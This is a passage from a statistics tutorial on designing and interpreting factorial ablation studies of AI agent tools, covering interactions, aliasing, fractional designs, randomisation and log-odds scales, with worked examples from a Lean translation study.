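Studies can report different numbers for the same interaction because they scale it differently. *Statistical Modelling*, a set of lecture notes, defines an interaction as half the difference between two simple effects. By that rule, F × S would be −5.6 instead of −11.1, and the three-way interaction would be 0.7 instead of 2.75, because it is halved twice. Halving puts interactions on the same scale as main effects, since each is then the average of one half of the cells minus the average of the other half. The unhalved version is easier to use, since −11.1 means that the gain from search is 11.1 points smaller when feedback is present.

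Software adds another complication. A regression for two factors has the form

y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃AB

where A and B are numbers that stand for "off" and "on". The choice of numbers changes the coefficients without changing the data or the fitted success rates. For the shop table, with A for code and B for the hint, the coefficients are:

| Coefficient | Off = 0, on = 1 | Off = −1, on = +1 | Off = −½, on = +½ |
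|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 20 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| b₁ (code) | 20 | 17.5 | 35 |
| b₂ (hint) | 10 | 12.5 | 25 |
| b₃ (code × hint) | 30 | 7.5 | 30 |

With 0/1 coding, b₁ is the simple effect of code without the hint. *Factorial versus multi‐arm multi‐stage designs for clinical trials with multiple treatments* gives the four cell means as b₀ for neither treatment, b₀ + b₁ for A alone, b₀ + b₂ for B alone and the sum of all four coefficients for both, so b₁ is the difference between A alone and neither. With −1/+1 coding, each single-factor coefficient is half that factor's main effect, because moving from −1 to +1 is a step of two, and b₃ is a quarter of the unhalved interaction. Coding the levels as −½ and +½ gives the main effects and the unhalved interaction directly.

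Simple effects can be mislabelled as main effects. *Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect* notes that 0/1 coding is the default in the statistics program R and says that it allows a direct reading of the "main effects", but in a model with an interaction term those are simple effects. The psychology paper *Successful Prediction Is Associated With Enhanced Encoding* explicitly distinguishes the two, and reports both by fitting the model with and without the interaction. For the Lean data, a regression with 0/1 coding and all the interactions would give coefficients of 13.25 for search, nearly twice its main effect, and −12.5 for F × S, because each coefficient would describe an agent without the remaining tools.

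### Adding a tool and removing it

Many studies use one-at-a-time ablations, which either add each tool separately to a bare agent or remove each tool separately from the full agent. Either design would have needed only four of the eight cells in the Lean study.

| Tool | Gain when added to no tools | Loss when removed from the full agent | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 41.50 | 24.50 | 32.3 |
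| Search | 13.25 | 1.75 | 6.8 |
| Translator | 4.75 | −1.50 | 0.9 |

Adding search to the bare agent gains 13.25 points, while removing it from the full agent loses only 1.75. Both figures are correct for the agent tested, but a researcher who only removed tools might call search dispensable. Without search, the bare agent has no way to check which names exist in Mathlib, whereas the full agent can still submit a guess to the compiler and learn from the error.

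Each number is one of the four simple effects that go into the main effect. The main effect of 6.8 doesn't answer either researcher's question better, because it isn't close to any of the simple effects, with two above 11 and two below 2. Someone deciding whether to pay for search in an agent that already has a compiler needs the results with feedback, and someone building an agent for a setting where Lean can't run needs the results without it.

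The main effect also depends on weighting the four combinations equally. If nine in ten agents had a compiler, with the translator still split evenly, the average gain from search would be 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 12.4, or about 2.4 points.

The two kinds of ablation also give different totals. All three tools together raise the score by 40.75 points. Adding each tool alone to the bare agent gives gains that total 59.5 points, which counts overlapping contributions more than once. Removing each tool alone from the full agent gives losses that total 24.75 points, because the remaining tools partly make up for the missing one.

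Adding the tools cumulatively avoids this problem, since the steps always sum to 40.75, but the gain attributed to each tool depends on the order. Search adds 13.25 points if it comes first. If feedback comes first, it adds 41.5 and search then adds 0.75. A chart of cumulative gains shows only one order, and a different order can make the same tool look valuable or useless. METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, which improved the scaffold one step at a time, has the same limitation.

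### Four patterns of cell means

An interaction is a single number, so very different tables can have the same interaction. The rates in this table are also invented, and A and B stand for any two settings.

| Pattern | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | 20% | 40% | 30% | 80% | +30 |
| Bottleneck | 20% | 40% | 20% | 70% | +30 |
| Substitution | 20% | 50% | 45% | 55% | −20 |
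| Interference | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% | −20 |

Two settings are complementary when their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* gives an extreme example, in which an experimenter tries to breed rabbits by changing one factor at a time. An empty hutch, a hutch with only a doe and a hutch with only a buck all produce no rabbits. The experimenter never tries a doe and a buck together, which is the only combination that works and one that a factorial design would include. Likewise, an agent that needs both a hint and a tool would show no gain in a study that added each one separately.

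A bottleneck is a one-sided form of complementarity in which B has no effect without A, although A can help without B. For example, a better plan may not help an agent that can't open the file it needs to process.

In substitution, each setting helps on its own, but having one reduces the benefit of adding the other. In interference, B helps on its own but lowers the score when added to A, here from 60% to 50%. The interaction is negative in both cases, so telling them apart requires the simple effect of B when A is present, which is positive or zero in substitution and negative in interference.

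Averaged over the translator, the Lean rates for neither tool, search alone, feedback alone and both are 22.1%, 34.5%, 60.0% and 61.25%. The tools substitute for each other, but unequally. Feedback removes nearly all of the gain from search, while search only reduces the gain from feedback from 37.9 points to 26.75. The compiler can reveal that a name is wrong, and it can also check the whole statement, which a lookup can't do.

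Zhang and colleagues call feedback the "capability bottleneck" because no agent without it did better than 36%. That is a fair description of a large main effect. But feedback is not a bottleneck for search in the table's sense, which would mean that search adds nothing without feedback, because search is most useful when feedback is missing.

The translator looks like a case of interference. Averaged over search, it raises the score from 26.4% to 30.25% without feedback and lowers it from 61.6% to 59.6% with feedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent may become anchored to a draft that isn't the best starting point. The two-point drop is small enough that it's equally plausible that the translator has no effect when the agent has a compiler.

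The pattern can also change with the outcome measured. If success means only that the translation compiles, the averages are 28.25% with neither tool, 47.75% with search alone, 92.5% with feedback alone and 88.4% with both. Search now lowers the score of an agent that has feedback, and the interaction is −23.6 points. The two tools therefore interfere with each other on this measure but substitute for each other on the other one. *Beyond Compilation* offers a partial explanation. On its 227 statements, without the translator, adding search to feedback cut the number that compiled from 203 to 189, but it also cut the number that compiled with the wrong meaning from 76 to 57, so a larger share of the compiling translations were faithful.

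The size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, also depends on whether success is measured in percentage points or log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success probability p.

### Evidence for a mechanism

The negative F × S interaction shows that the gains from feedback and search overlap, but not why. Zhang and colleagues propose that the two tools supply some of the same information. For example, if the agent uses a name that doesn't exist in Mathlib, the compiler's error reveals the mistake, but a lookup beforehand would have prevented it. The lookups also run on the same Lean installation as the compiler.

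If this explanation is right, an agent that can look names up should also need the compiler less often. The logs of tool calls, which are complete for 384 of the theorems, can be used to check this.

| Tools available | Compiler calls | Search calls | Drafts requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 1,496 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback, search | 1,050 | 1,726 | 0 |
| Translator, feedback | 1,374 | 0 | 257 |
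| Translator, feedback, search | 1,008 | 1,913 | 112 |

Adding search reduced compiler calls by 29.8% without the translator and by 26.6% with it. A run stops as soon as a version compiles, so fewer calls usually mean fewer failed attempts. The logs record about four and a half search calls per theorem, so the tiny gain in score was not due to the agent ignoring the search tool.

But the logs also fit another explanation. The agent has only 24 steps, and every search uses one. Search may have replaced some failed compilations, or it may have used up steps the agent needed for repairs. The second possibility would explain why the compile rate fell by about four points when search was added to feedback. *Beyond Compilation* found a similar drop of 5.1 points (95% interval 1.8 to 8.6), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

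Two further checks would help separate these explanations. If lookups prevent wrong names, errors about unknown names should fall more than other kinds of error. If search takes steps away from repairs, more runs should reach the 24-step limit, and raising the limit should restore the compile rate. A stronger test would be to have the compiler report only "pass" or "fail", with no error messages. If overlapping information causes the interaction, search should then regain much of the value it has for an agent without feedback.

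Zhang and colleagues also suggest that search makes the agent cheaper to run, but the logs are weaker evidence for this. Without the translator, search reduced compiler calls by 446 but added 1,726 search calls, so the total rose from 1,496 to 2,776. Search saves money only if a lookup costs much less than a compilation, including the cost of the model's reading and writing at each step.

The last column of the table shows that the full agent asked the translator for 112 drafts on 384 theorems, so it used the translator on at most 29% of them. The change of −1.5 points is therefore the effect of offering the translator to an agent that seldom used it. An agent that had to start from a draft every time might do noticeably better or worse.

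### The no-tools cell and the margins of error

The cell with no tools also lacks the agent loop. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2's score from a single attempt, reasoning that a loop without tools amounts to the same thing. That isn't quite true, because a model with several steps could write a draft, reread the theorem and correct itself. The 13.25-point gain from adding search to the bare agent may therefore include some benefit from the loop.

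To see how much this could matter, suppose that a loop without tools would have scored 5 points higher, at 24.75%. The gain from adding search would fall to 8.25 points, and its main effect would fall by a quarter of 5, to 5.6. F × S and F × T would each move by half of 5, from −11.1 to −8.6 and from −5.9 to −3.4. The main effect of feedback would still be 31 points.

The four cells with the translator are all agent loops, so they are a cleaner check. F × S in those cells is −9.75, close to the overall figure. The single-attempt baseline therefore doesn't create the substitution between feedback and search, although it may exaggerate its size.

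Sampling error matters more for the smaller interactions. Treating the eight cells as independent samples of 400 theorems each gives a 95% margin of about ±6.5 points for each two-way interaction, twice as wide as for a main effect. F × S is clearly negative, with an interval from about −17.6 to −4.6. The interval for F × T runs from −12.4 to +0.6, so the study doesn't clearly establish that feedback reduces the value of the translator. The margin for the three-way interaction is about ±13 points, so the estimate of +2.75 is almost uninformative.

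This approximation ignores that every cell uses the same theorems. *Beyond Compilation* accounts for this by resampling whole statements with all eight of their outcomes. It reports −10.8 for F × S (interval −17.2 to −4.4) and −4.6 for F × T (interval −10.1 to +0.9). The conclusions are the same, but this is not an independent replication, because the statements come from the same four textbooks and the agent has the same design.

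A change in the mix of theorems helps to explain why the main effect of feedback dropped from 32.3 points in the first study to 27.2 in the second. In the first study, feedback added 53 points in complex analysis and about 20 in algebra and topology. Complex analysis supplied a quarter of the theorems in that study but only 8% of the statements in the second. Even a precisely measured main effect is an average over the particular tasks and tools studied.

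It may also be particular to one model. Zhang and colleagues also ran the full agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both reached 65.5%, from single-attempt scores of 28.5% and 28.0%. They conclude that the dominance of compiler feedback is "structural rather than model-specific". The three tools together did help all three models by similar amounts, between 37 and 41 points. But the other two models never ran with only some of the tools, so the results don't show which tool is responsible for their gains. Running the full agent without feedback on each of them would be a start, and would add only two cells to the design.

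## Choosing which combinations to run

Completing the Lean table for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would take twelve more cells, or 4,800 more runs on the 400 theorems. Few researchers can run every combination that interests them, and the combinations they leave out determine which effects they can estimate. For four components that an agent may have or lack, the usual designs compare as follows.

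| Design | Cells | What the researcher can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, added to the bare agent | 5 | The gain from each component alone |
| One at a time, removed from the full agent | 5 | The loss from each component when the other three remain |
| Full factorial | 16 | Four main effects, six two-way interactions and five higher ones |
| Half of the factorial, well chosen | 8 | Four main effects and three sums of two-way interactions, if higher interactions are negligible |

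*The Little Scientist* (2026), which tests what the scientific method adds to an agent, mostly removes one component at a time from a full scaffold. One version makes no predictions before it tests an idea, another has no lasting memory of causal mechanisms, and another gets a single overall score instead of detailed feedback. There is also a version with no scaffold, but none that lacks just two components. If some components overlap, as search and feedback do in the Lean study, the version with no scaffold might do much worse than you would expect from adding up the losses from removing each component alone, but its score wouldn't show which components overlap.

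### How a factorial reuses its runs

The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) that large, complex experiments are more efficient than simple ones. Agricultural researchers commonly held that a field trial should address one question at a time, a view he called "wholly mistaken". Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, explained that the efficiency comes from using each plot for more than one comparison. When an experiment combines every crop variety with every level of fertiliser, each plot contributes to both the comparison of varieties and the comparison of fertilisers.

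Suppose a researcher has 240 runs to study how three tools affect an agent. A one-at-a-time study has four cells of 60 runs, so it estimates each tool's effect by comparing 60 runs with 60 others. A full factorial has eight cells of 30 runs. Each tool is on in four cells and off in the other four, so the factorial estimates each main effect by comparing 120 runs with 120 others. The one-at-a-time study would need 480 runs to match that precision.

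This advantage applies only to the main effects. If the tools interact and the researcher wants the effect of search for the bare agent alone, the factorial compares only 30 runs with 30, which is worse than the one-at-a-time study. Interactions are even harder to estimate. Jerzy Neyman raised this objection when Yates presented his paper, according to VSNi's *The rule of three*, a history of the statisticians at the Rothamsted research station.

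Yates had a good reason to accept the loss. In his example, a researcher tests fertilisers for three years on one variety of a crop, and then a colleague finds a much better variety. Nobody knows whether the fertiliser results hold for the new variety. Someone who ablates tools on one language model faces the same problem when a better model comes out. Crossing the tools with two or three models at least shows whether the tools' effects differ between those models.

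### Doubling, and the case for running a fraction

The main objection to a full factorial is its size. Each added two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so five factors need 32 cells and seven need 128. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five agent components and called even that a substantial computational commitment.

A fractional design runs only a planned subset of the cells. Yates showed how well this can work with the example of weighing seven light objects on a scale that also needs a zero correction. The obvious method takes eight readings, one for each object and one for the empty scale, and subtracts the empty reading from each of the others. Yates instead weighed all seven objects together once, then seven different groups of three. Each object is on the scale in four weighings and off it in four, and every other object appears twice in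 each set of four. Subtracting the average reading without an object from the average with it therefore cancels out the other objects. Each estimated weight uses all eight readings, and its variance is a quarter of that from the obvious method.

The method works because the combined weight of several objects is the sum of their individual weights. Yates noted that his eight weighings correspond to the eight cells of a three-factor experiment, with the seven objects taking the place of its three main effects and four interactions. A researcher could test seven agent components in eight cells the same way, but any interaction between two components would then change the apparent effect of a third.

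Fractions therefore depend on assumptions about which effects are small. One is effect sparsity, which means that only a few of the possible effects matter. Another is heredity, which means that interactions occur mainly between factors with sizeable main effects. Yates expected interactions among three or more factors to be small as a rule, but he thought experimenters could rarely ignore all interactions safely.

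*System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) measured regularities of this kind across 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. The survey is useful for planning, but two components of an agent may overlap or clash for reasons that don't arise in other fields. Agent studies that ran every combination provide more direct evidence.

The Lean study fits both assumptions fairly well. The effect of feedback is far larger than any other, and the largest interaction is between feedback and search, the two tools with the largest main effects.

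Liu's results also seem to support sparsity. The five components were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main test used the small model Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require combining facts. A formula with only main effects accounted for 91.6% of the variation between the 32 cells. Adding all two-way interactions raised this to 93.7% but made the formula worse at predicting cells left out of the fit. Liu concludes that researchers can assess each component independently.

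That conclusion goes too far, because one component dominates the variation. On a score from 0 to 1, the cells with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without it 0.043. Any formula that captures this gap will account for most of the variation, even if it gets the other components wrong. The smaller differences matter to someone who has already decided to give the agent tools. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of the larger Llama-3.1-70B from 0.369 to 0.441. The larger model's result comes from one set of runs, so it may not hold up. If it does, whether to add reflection depends on the model, which a study of main effects would not show.

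### Aliasing in the Lean results

Suppose Zhang and colleagues had run only four of their eight cells, namely each tool alone and all three together. The design looks balanced, since each tool is on in two cells and off in two. The translator's effect would be:

(60.50 + 24.50) / 2 − (61.25 + 33.00) / 2 = 42.50 − 47.12 = −4.62

The full table gives +0.94. The reason for the difference is that the two cells with the translator have either both of the other tools or neither, while the two cells without it have exactly one. That contrast also measures the interaction between feedback and search. The four cells give one number for two effects, which statisticians call aliasing. Half of the F × S interaction of −11.12 enters the estimate, because the calculation averages over pairs of cells:

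0.94 + ½ × (−11.12) = −4.62

The four cells that this study would have left out have the opposite error, as the last column shows.

| Tool | All eight cells | Each tool alone, and all three | No tools, and each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | +0.9 | −4.6 | +6.5 |
| Feedback | +32.3 | +32.1 | +32.5 |
| Search | +6.8 | +3.9 | +9.8 |

The estimated effect of feedback hardly changes, because its alias is the tiny interaction between search and the translator. But the translator looks harmful in one half of the table and about as useful as search in the other. Testing more theorems would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. Running the missing half fixes the problem, because averaging the estimates from the two halves removes the interaction from each main effect. Half the difference between those estimates gives the interaction's contribution.

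### Resolution

The plus and minus signs that define an interaction also show which effects a fraction mixes. In the four Lean cells above, the signs of T, F and S always multiply to plus. Statisticians write this as I = TFS and call it the defining relation. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of such designs, notes that every regular fraction has one. Removing an effect's letters from TFS leaves its alias, the effect it is mixed with, so T is mixed with F × S, and F with T × S.

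The resolution of a half fraction is the number of letters in its defining relation, conventionally written in Roman numerals. The Lean half has resolution III, so main effects are aliased with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are not aliased with two-way interactions, but two-way interactions are aliased with one another. At resolution V, two-way interactions are aliased with three-way interactions instead.

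*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a resolution IV design that runs half of the 2⁴ cells, written 2^(4−1). The agent writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground. The four components are semantic search over the documentation (R), a check that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files (S), the same check as a tool the agent can call while working (X), and a short memory sheet of useful vocabulary (M). The eight cells are those with zero, two or four components, so the defining relation is I = RSXM. Each score is the similarity to a reference file, from 0 to 1, averaged over 17 tasks and three runs.

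| Components | Score | Components | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | X, M | 0.921 |
| R, M | 0.885 | R, X | 0.893 |
| S, M | 0.919 | S, X | 0.917 |
| R, S | 0.857 | R, S, X, M | 0.885 |

Retrieval has a main effect of −0.037, and the main effects of the other three components are within about 0.011 of zero. The retrieval result is fairly convincing because all four cells with retrieval scored below all four without it. Retrieval's main effect is aliased with the three-way interaction of the other components, but that interaction would have to be large to produce this pattern.

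The interactions are less clear. Ho and colleagues chose a factorial partly because a one-at-a-time ablation could miss two components that help only when combined, and they give R and S as an example. But their design aliases R × S with X × M, so a single contrast measures both. The four cells on one side of that contrast average 0.893 and the other four average 0.904, a difference of −0.010. Both interactions may be negligible, or a benefit from combining R and S may have cancelled out a clash between X and M. The design also has no cell with exactly one component, so the study can't measure the gain from adding any of them to the bare agent.

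Running a few extra combinations can test the assumptions behind a fractional design. Ho and colleagues added the combination of S, X and M. The main effects alone predict a score of 0.923 for it, and it scored 0.911. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.018), so the prediction is about as close as the noise allows, although one combination is a limited test.

Five factors allow a better fraction. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of how to train small language models, switched five training choices on and off in 16 of the 32 possible configurations. Its defining relation has five letters, so the design has resolution V. All 16 configurations have an odd number of choices switched on, which leaves out the baseline with none, and the paper uses that baseline only in separate comparisons. The other half, with an even number switched on,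 has the same resolution and includes the baseline, so it is often better for an agent study whose readers want to know how the bare agent did.

### Every task in every cell

Task difficulty usually affects the score much more than any tool does. Suppose an agent solves six of 12 tasks 80% of the time and the other six 20% of the time, and a tool has no effect. A researcher who randomly assigns six tasks to the cell with the tool and six to the cell without it will get an even split of easy tasks only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of cases, one cell has at least two more easy tasks than the other, and the tool appears to change the success rate by 20 points or more.

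Running all 12 tasks in both cells removes this error, because each task is compared with itself. Statisticians call this blocking, with each task as a block. Blocking also lets the researcher see whether a tool helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

### Randomising the order

The order of runs matters too. In 1852, researchers at Rothamsted laid out a barley experiment with each form of nitrogen on its own strip across the field. All four plots with rape cake, a nitrogen-rich fertiliser, did better than all four without nitrogen. Yates pointed out that a gradual increase in soil fertility along the field could have produced the same result. If the researchers had placed the treatments at random, the result would have been good evidence that rape cake works.

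With agents, the order of runs can cause the same problem as position in the field. A company hosting a model may change its serving software, and websites change their pages. If a researcher runs all the cells without code execution one week and all those with it the next, any change between the weeks becomes part of the measured effect of code execution. It is better to take one task at a time and run it once in every cell, in random order. A change in the model then affects all the cells about equally. A change to a website still affects only the cells with web access, so researchers should also record the time of each run and, where possible, save copies of the pages.

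If a usage limit allows only half the cells per day, the two halves of the Lean table are a good way to divide them. Each tool is on in two cells and off in two on both days, so a uniform shift between days cancels out of the main effects and two-way interactions and affects only the three-way interaction. Stopping after one day would distort the translator's effect, but running the other half removes that distortion.

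Some factors are slow to switch. A laboratory that runs its own models may need a long time to load each one, so it will want to finish all the runs with one model before loading the next. Yates describes an equivalent arrangement, the split plot, in which experimenters sowed each variety of oats on a whole plot and divided the plot into four for different amounts of nitrogen. The error variance was 3.4 times as large for comparing varieties as for comparing amounts of nitrogen. Likewise, a fault in loading a model would affect every run until the next load. Loading each model several times, in alternation, makes such a fault visible.

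### Impossible cells and crashed runs

Some combinations are impossible to run. *The Little Scientist* includes post-mortems, in which the agent compares its predictions with the results. An agent can't do this without predictions, so a 2 × 2 design crossing predictions with post-mortems has an impossible cell. The researcher should instead treat them as a single factor with three levels: neither, predictions alone, and predictions with post-mortems. This allows the researcher to estimate what each step adds, but they should not report an interaction.

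Other cells are duplicates. In Yates's example, an experiment crosses three forms of nitrogen with three amounts, one of which is zero, so three of the nine combinations are the same treatment, no nitrogen. Similarly, a study that crosses three search engines with budgets of 0, 5 and 20 searches has only seven distinct cells, and any differences among the three zero-search cells are noise.

If a cell is possible but missing, a researcher can estimate its value by making an assumption. The Lean study can be used to check one such estimate. If its cell with no tools were missing, assuming a three-way interaction of zero would give a value of 22.5%. The actual figure was 19.75%, from a single attempt without an agent loop. The estimate is reasonable here, but it follows from the assumption and adds no evidence about the missing cell. A paper that fills a cell this way should clearly label the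 value as an estimate.

Ho and colleagues left more serious gaps on their ten harder tasks, where they ran only the bare agent and three other component combinations. The bare agent scored 0.720 and the others between 0.768 and 0.783. All three had the validator tool (X), so the scores show that the combinations help, but not how much of the gain comes from the validator.

A study needs a rule for scoring crashed runs, and that rule can change the result. Ho and colleagues gave timeouts and empty or unreadable files a score of zero. On one of the harder tasks, the bare agent averaged 0.541 over three runs, one of which scored zero because its file was unreadable. The other two must have averaged about 0.81, close to the 0.825 scored by the most developed version of their system. Excluding the failed run would remove nearly all of the gain on that task and cut the average gain over all ten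 tasks from 0.069 to about 0.042.

Counting the failure as zero is the right choice here, because producing a usable file is part of the agent's job. But the researcher can repeat a run that stops because the power failed, whichever cell it belongs to. Timeouts need more care, because if a slow tool causes them, they are part of the effect of offering that tool.

### A plan with 480 runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether code execution helps as much without guidance as with it, and whether the answer depends on the model. The tasks are 12 files of shop orders like the one in the earlier example. The plan crosses two models, two levels of guidance (the question alone, or the question with a note that some dates put the month first) and two levels of tool access (with or without code execution). Running each task five times in each combination takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 12 × 5 = 480 runs.

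The researcher divides the runs into 60 blocks. Each block is one repeat of one task, run in all eight cells in random order, and the blocks are also in random order. The plan gives these estimates.

| Effect | Runs compared |
|---|---|
| Main effect of model, guidance or tools | 240 with 240 |
| Effect of tools at one level of guidance, averaged over models | 120 with 120 |
| Effect of tools for one model at one level of guidance | 60 with 60 |
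| Any two-way interaction | Four groups of 120 |
| Three-way interaction | Eight groups of 60 |
| Effect of tools on one task, averaged over models and guidance | 20 with 20 |

The guidance × tools interaction answers the main question, and the three-way interaction shows whether the answer differs between the two models. No effects are aliased, but the model factor measures only the difference between these two models. The 480 runs also cover only 12 tasks, which limits the precision of estimates for other tasks.

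Suppose the researcher also wants to compare a small token budget with a large one. Adding this fourth factor to a full factorial gives 16 cells and 960 runs. A resolution IV half fraction keeps the total at 480, but aliases guidance × tools with model × budget. A larger budget could easily help one model more than the other, as the step limits did in the study of computer-using agents by Jia and colleagues. The researcher could then mistake this effect for an interaction between guidance and tools.

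A different half would give a clearer answer to the main question. If the researcher runs only the cells where the signs of model, guidance and budget multiply to plus, guidance × tools is aliased only with a three-way interaction. However, the main effect of guidance is then aliased with model × budget. This half has resolution III, so a design with higher resolution is not always better.

Cutting repeats is usually a better way to save runs than cutting cells. Running all 16 cells with three repeats instead of five takes 576 runs, only a fifth more than the original plan. Each main effect then compares two groups of 288 runs, the guidance × tools interaction compares four groups of 144, and every effect can be estimated separately.

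## Percentage points, log-odds and scores near the limits

Two factors can interact on one scale for measuring success but not on another. Suppose that in the 480-run plan, the note about dates raises the weaker model's success rate from 5% to 20% and the stronger model's from 50% to about 83%.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 5% | 50% |
| With the note | 20% | 83% |
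| Gain in percentage points | 15 | 33 |
| Success rate multiplied by | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.56 | 1.56 |

In percentage points, the stronger model gains more than twice as much as the weaker one, an interaction of about 18 points. As a ratio, the weaker model gains more. In log-odds, there is no interaction. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), rise from 0.053 to 0.25 for the weaker model and from 1 to 4.75 for the stronger one. Both increase by a factor of 4.75, so each model gains ln(4.75) ≈ 1.56 in log-odds.

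The scales give different results because the same change in percentage points is a larger change in log-odds near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

### Removable and crossover interactions

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists about this problem with an invented memory experiment. People recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. Forgetting means losing stored information, and nobody knows the curve that links the amount of information to the chance of recall, so the larger drop doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves for the same recall scores. On two of them, people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. On the third they forget equally fast in both conditions,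 and on the fourth they forget more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

All four curves are monotonic, so more information always gives a higher chance of recall. An interaction is removable if some monotonic change of scale makes it disappear. A crossover interaction, where a factor helps at one level of the other factor and hurts at another, is not removable, because a monotonic change of scale never changes which of two scores is higher. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, as the log-odds curve is, doesn't help unless its exact form is also known.

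*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) adds a borderline class, where one factor has exactly no effect at one level of the other. Of the four invented patterns from earlier, interference is a crossover, while complementarity and substitution are removable. The complementarity table had rates of 20%, 40%, 30% and 80%, and its interaction vanishes on any scale where the step from 20% to 30% is the same size as the step from 40% to 80%. Log-odds is not such a scale, and still gives an interaction of 1.25. The bottleneck is borderline because it depends on B adding exactly nothing without A, which is hard to establish, particularly if the task without A is so difficult that every agent fails.

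In a 2 × 2 table, the interaction is a crossover if half of it is larger than at least one of the main effects, ignoring signs. The smaller main effect, rather than the interaction, is then ambiguous, because a change of scale can alter which of two opposite simple effects is larger. The subtitle of *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) states the general rule that the smallest effect in such a table is always uninterpretable.

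In larger tables, an interaction can remain on every scale even without a crossover. Loftus gives an example with three levels of each factor. In an agent study, the two factors could be model and guidance.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| p | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Every row rises from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom, so there is no crossover interaction. Suppose some scale made each cell the sum of a row effect and a column effect. Since rb (70%) is higher than qc (65%), r + b > q + c. Since qa (45%) is higher than pb (35%), q + a > p + b. Adding these and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But ra (50%) is lower than pc (55%), so no such scale exists.

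Wagenmakers and colleagues found that few psychologists had absorbed the lesson. Of the 66 significant 2 × 2 interactions they found in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, only four were crossovers. When they showed a removable interaction to 100 students and academics, four recognised it as removable. They don't object to claims about the scores themselves, such as that older people forget more words in a week, but it is a mistake to assume that the same interaction holds for the process behind the scores.

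### The interaction coefficient in a logistic regression

Logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that are either success or failure, adds up effects in log-odds. Its interaction coefficient is therefore an interaction in log-odds. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that the interaction in probabilities has a different size and can even have the opposite sign. For two factors coded 0 and 1, Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give the probability version as

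F(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − F(b₀ + b₁) − F(b₀ + b₂) + F(b₀)

where F(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns log-odds back into a probability. In the example with the note about dates, b₀ is −2.94, b₁ (the stronger model) is 2.94, b₂ (the note) is 1.56 and b₃ is zero. The formula gives 83 − 50 − 20 + 5, or 18 points, with no interaction coefficient at all.

The interaction can have opposite signs in points and in log-odds. Suppose a tool raises one model's score from 50% to 80% and another's from 90% to 98%. The gains are 30 and 8 points, so the interaction is −22 points. But the odds multiply by 4 for the first model and by 5.4 for the second, so b₃ is +0.31. A significance test on b₃ therefore doesn't test the interaction in points. The value of e^b₃, here 1.36, is the ratio of the two odds ratios, 5.4 to 4, and doesn't mean that the tool is 36% more effective with the second model. Norton and colleagues cite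 a survey of 72 articles in economics journals that used such interaction terms, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly.

The interaction coefficient, b₃, can be converted to percentage points in a way that keeps its sign. The calculation takes the success rate with both factors on and subtracts the rate the model would predict if b₃ were zero. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, credit this method to Puhani (2008), who used it for before-and-after studies with a control group. For the shop table, adding the separate gains in log-odds predicts a 53% success rate with both the hint and code. The actual rate was 80%, so the interaction adds 27 points when the agent has both.

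### The Lean interaction in log-odds

The negative interaction between feedback and search in the Lean study could come from the percentage scale, since agents that scored 20% to 25% had more room to improve with search than those near 60%. Recalculating the four simple effects of search from the rates that Zhang and colleagues report partly tests this.

| Other tools | Gain from search (points) | Gain from search (log-odds) |
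|---|---|---|
| None | +13.25 | +0.69 |
| Translator | +11.50 | +0.55 |
| Feedback | +0.75 | +0.03 |
| Translator, feedback | +1.75 | +0.07 |

In log-odds, search adds 0.62 on average without feedback and 0.05 with it, an interaction of −0.57. Treating the cells as independent samples gives a 95% margin of about ±0.30, so the interaction is still distinguishable from zero on this scale. If search had multiplied the odds as much with feedback as it did for the bare agent, the agent with both tools would have translated 76% of the theorems faithfully, instead of the 62% it did.

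Another scale could still remove the interaction, because search raises the score with or without feedback, and feedback raises it with or without search. The interaction for compile rate is firmer because it is a crossover. Search raised the compile rate without feedback but lowered it with feedback.

### A possible ceiling near 60%

The four cells with feedback all lie between 58.75% and 62%. Perhaps the agent can't succeed on about 150 of the 400 theorems, because it can't express them properly in Lean or the judges reject even good translations. Feedback alone would then bring the agent close to the highest possible score, and search could add little, even if the two tools helped in entirely different ways.

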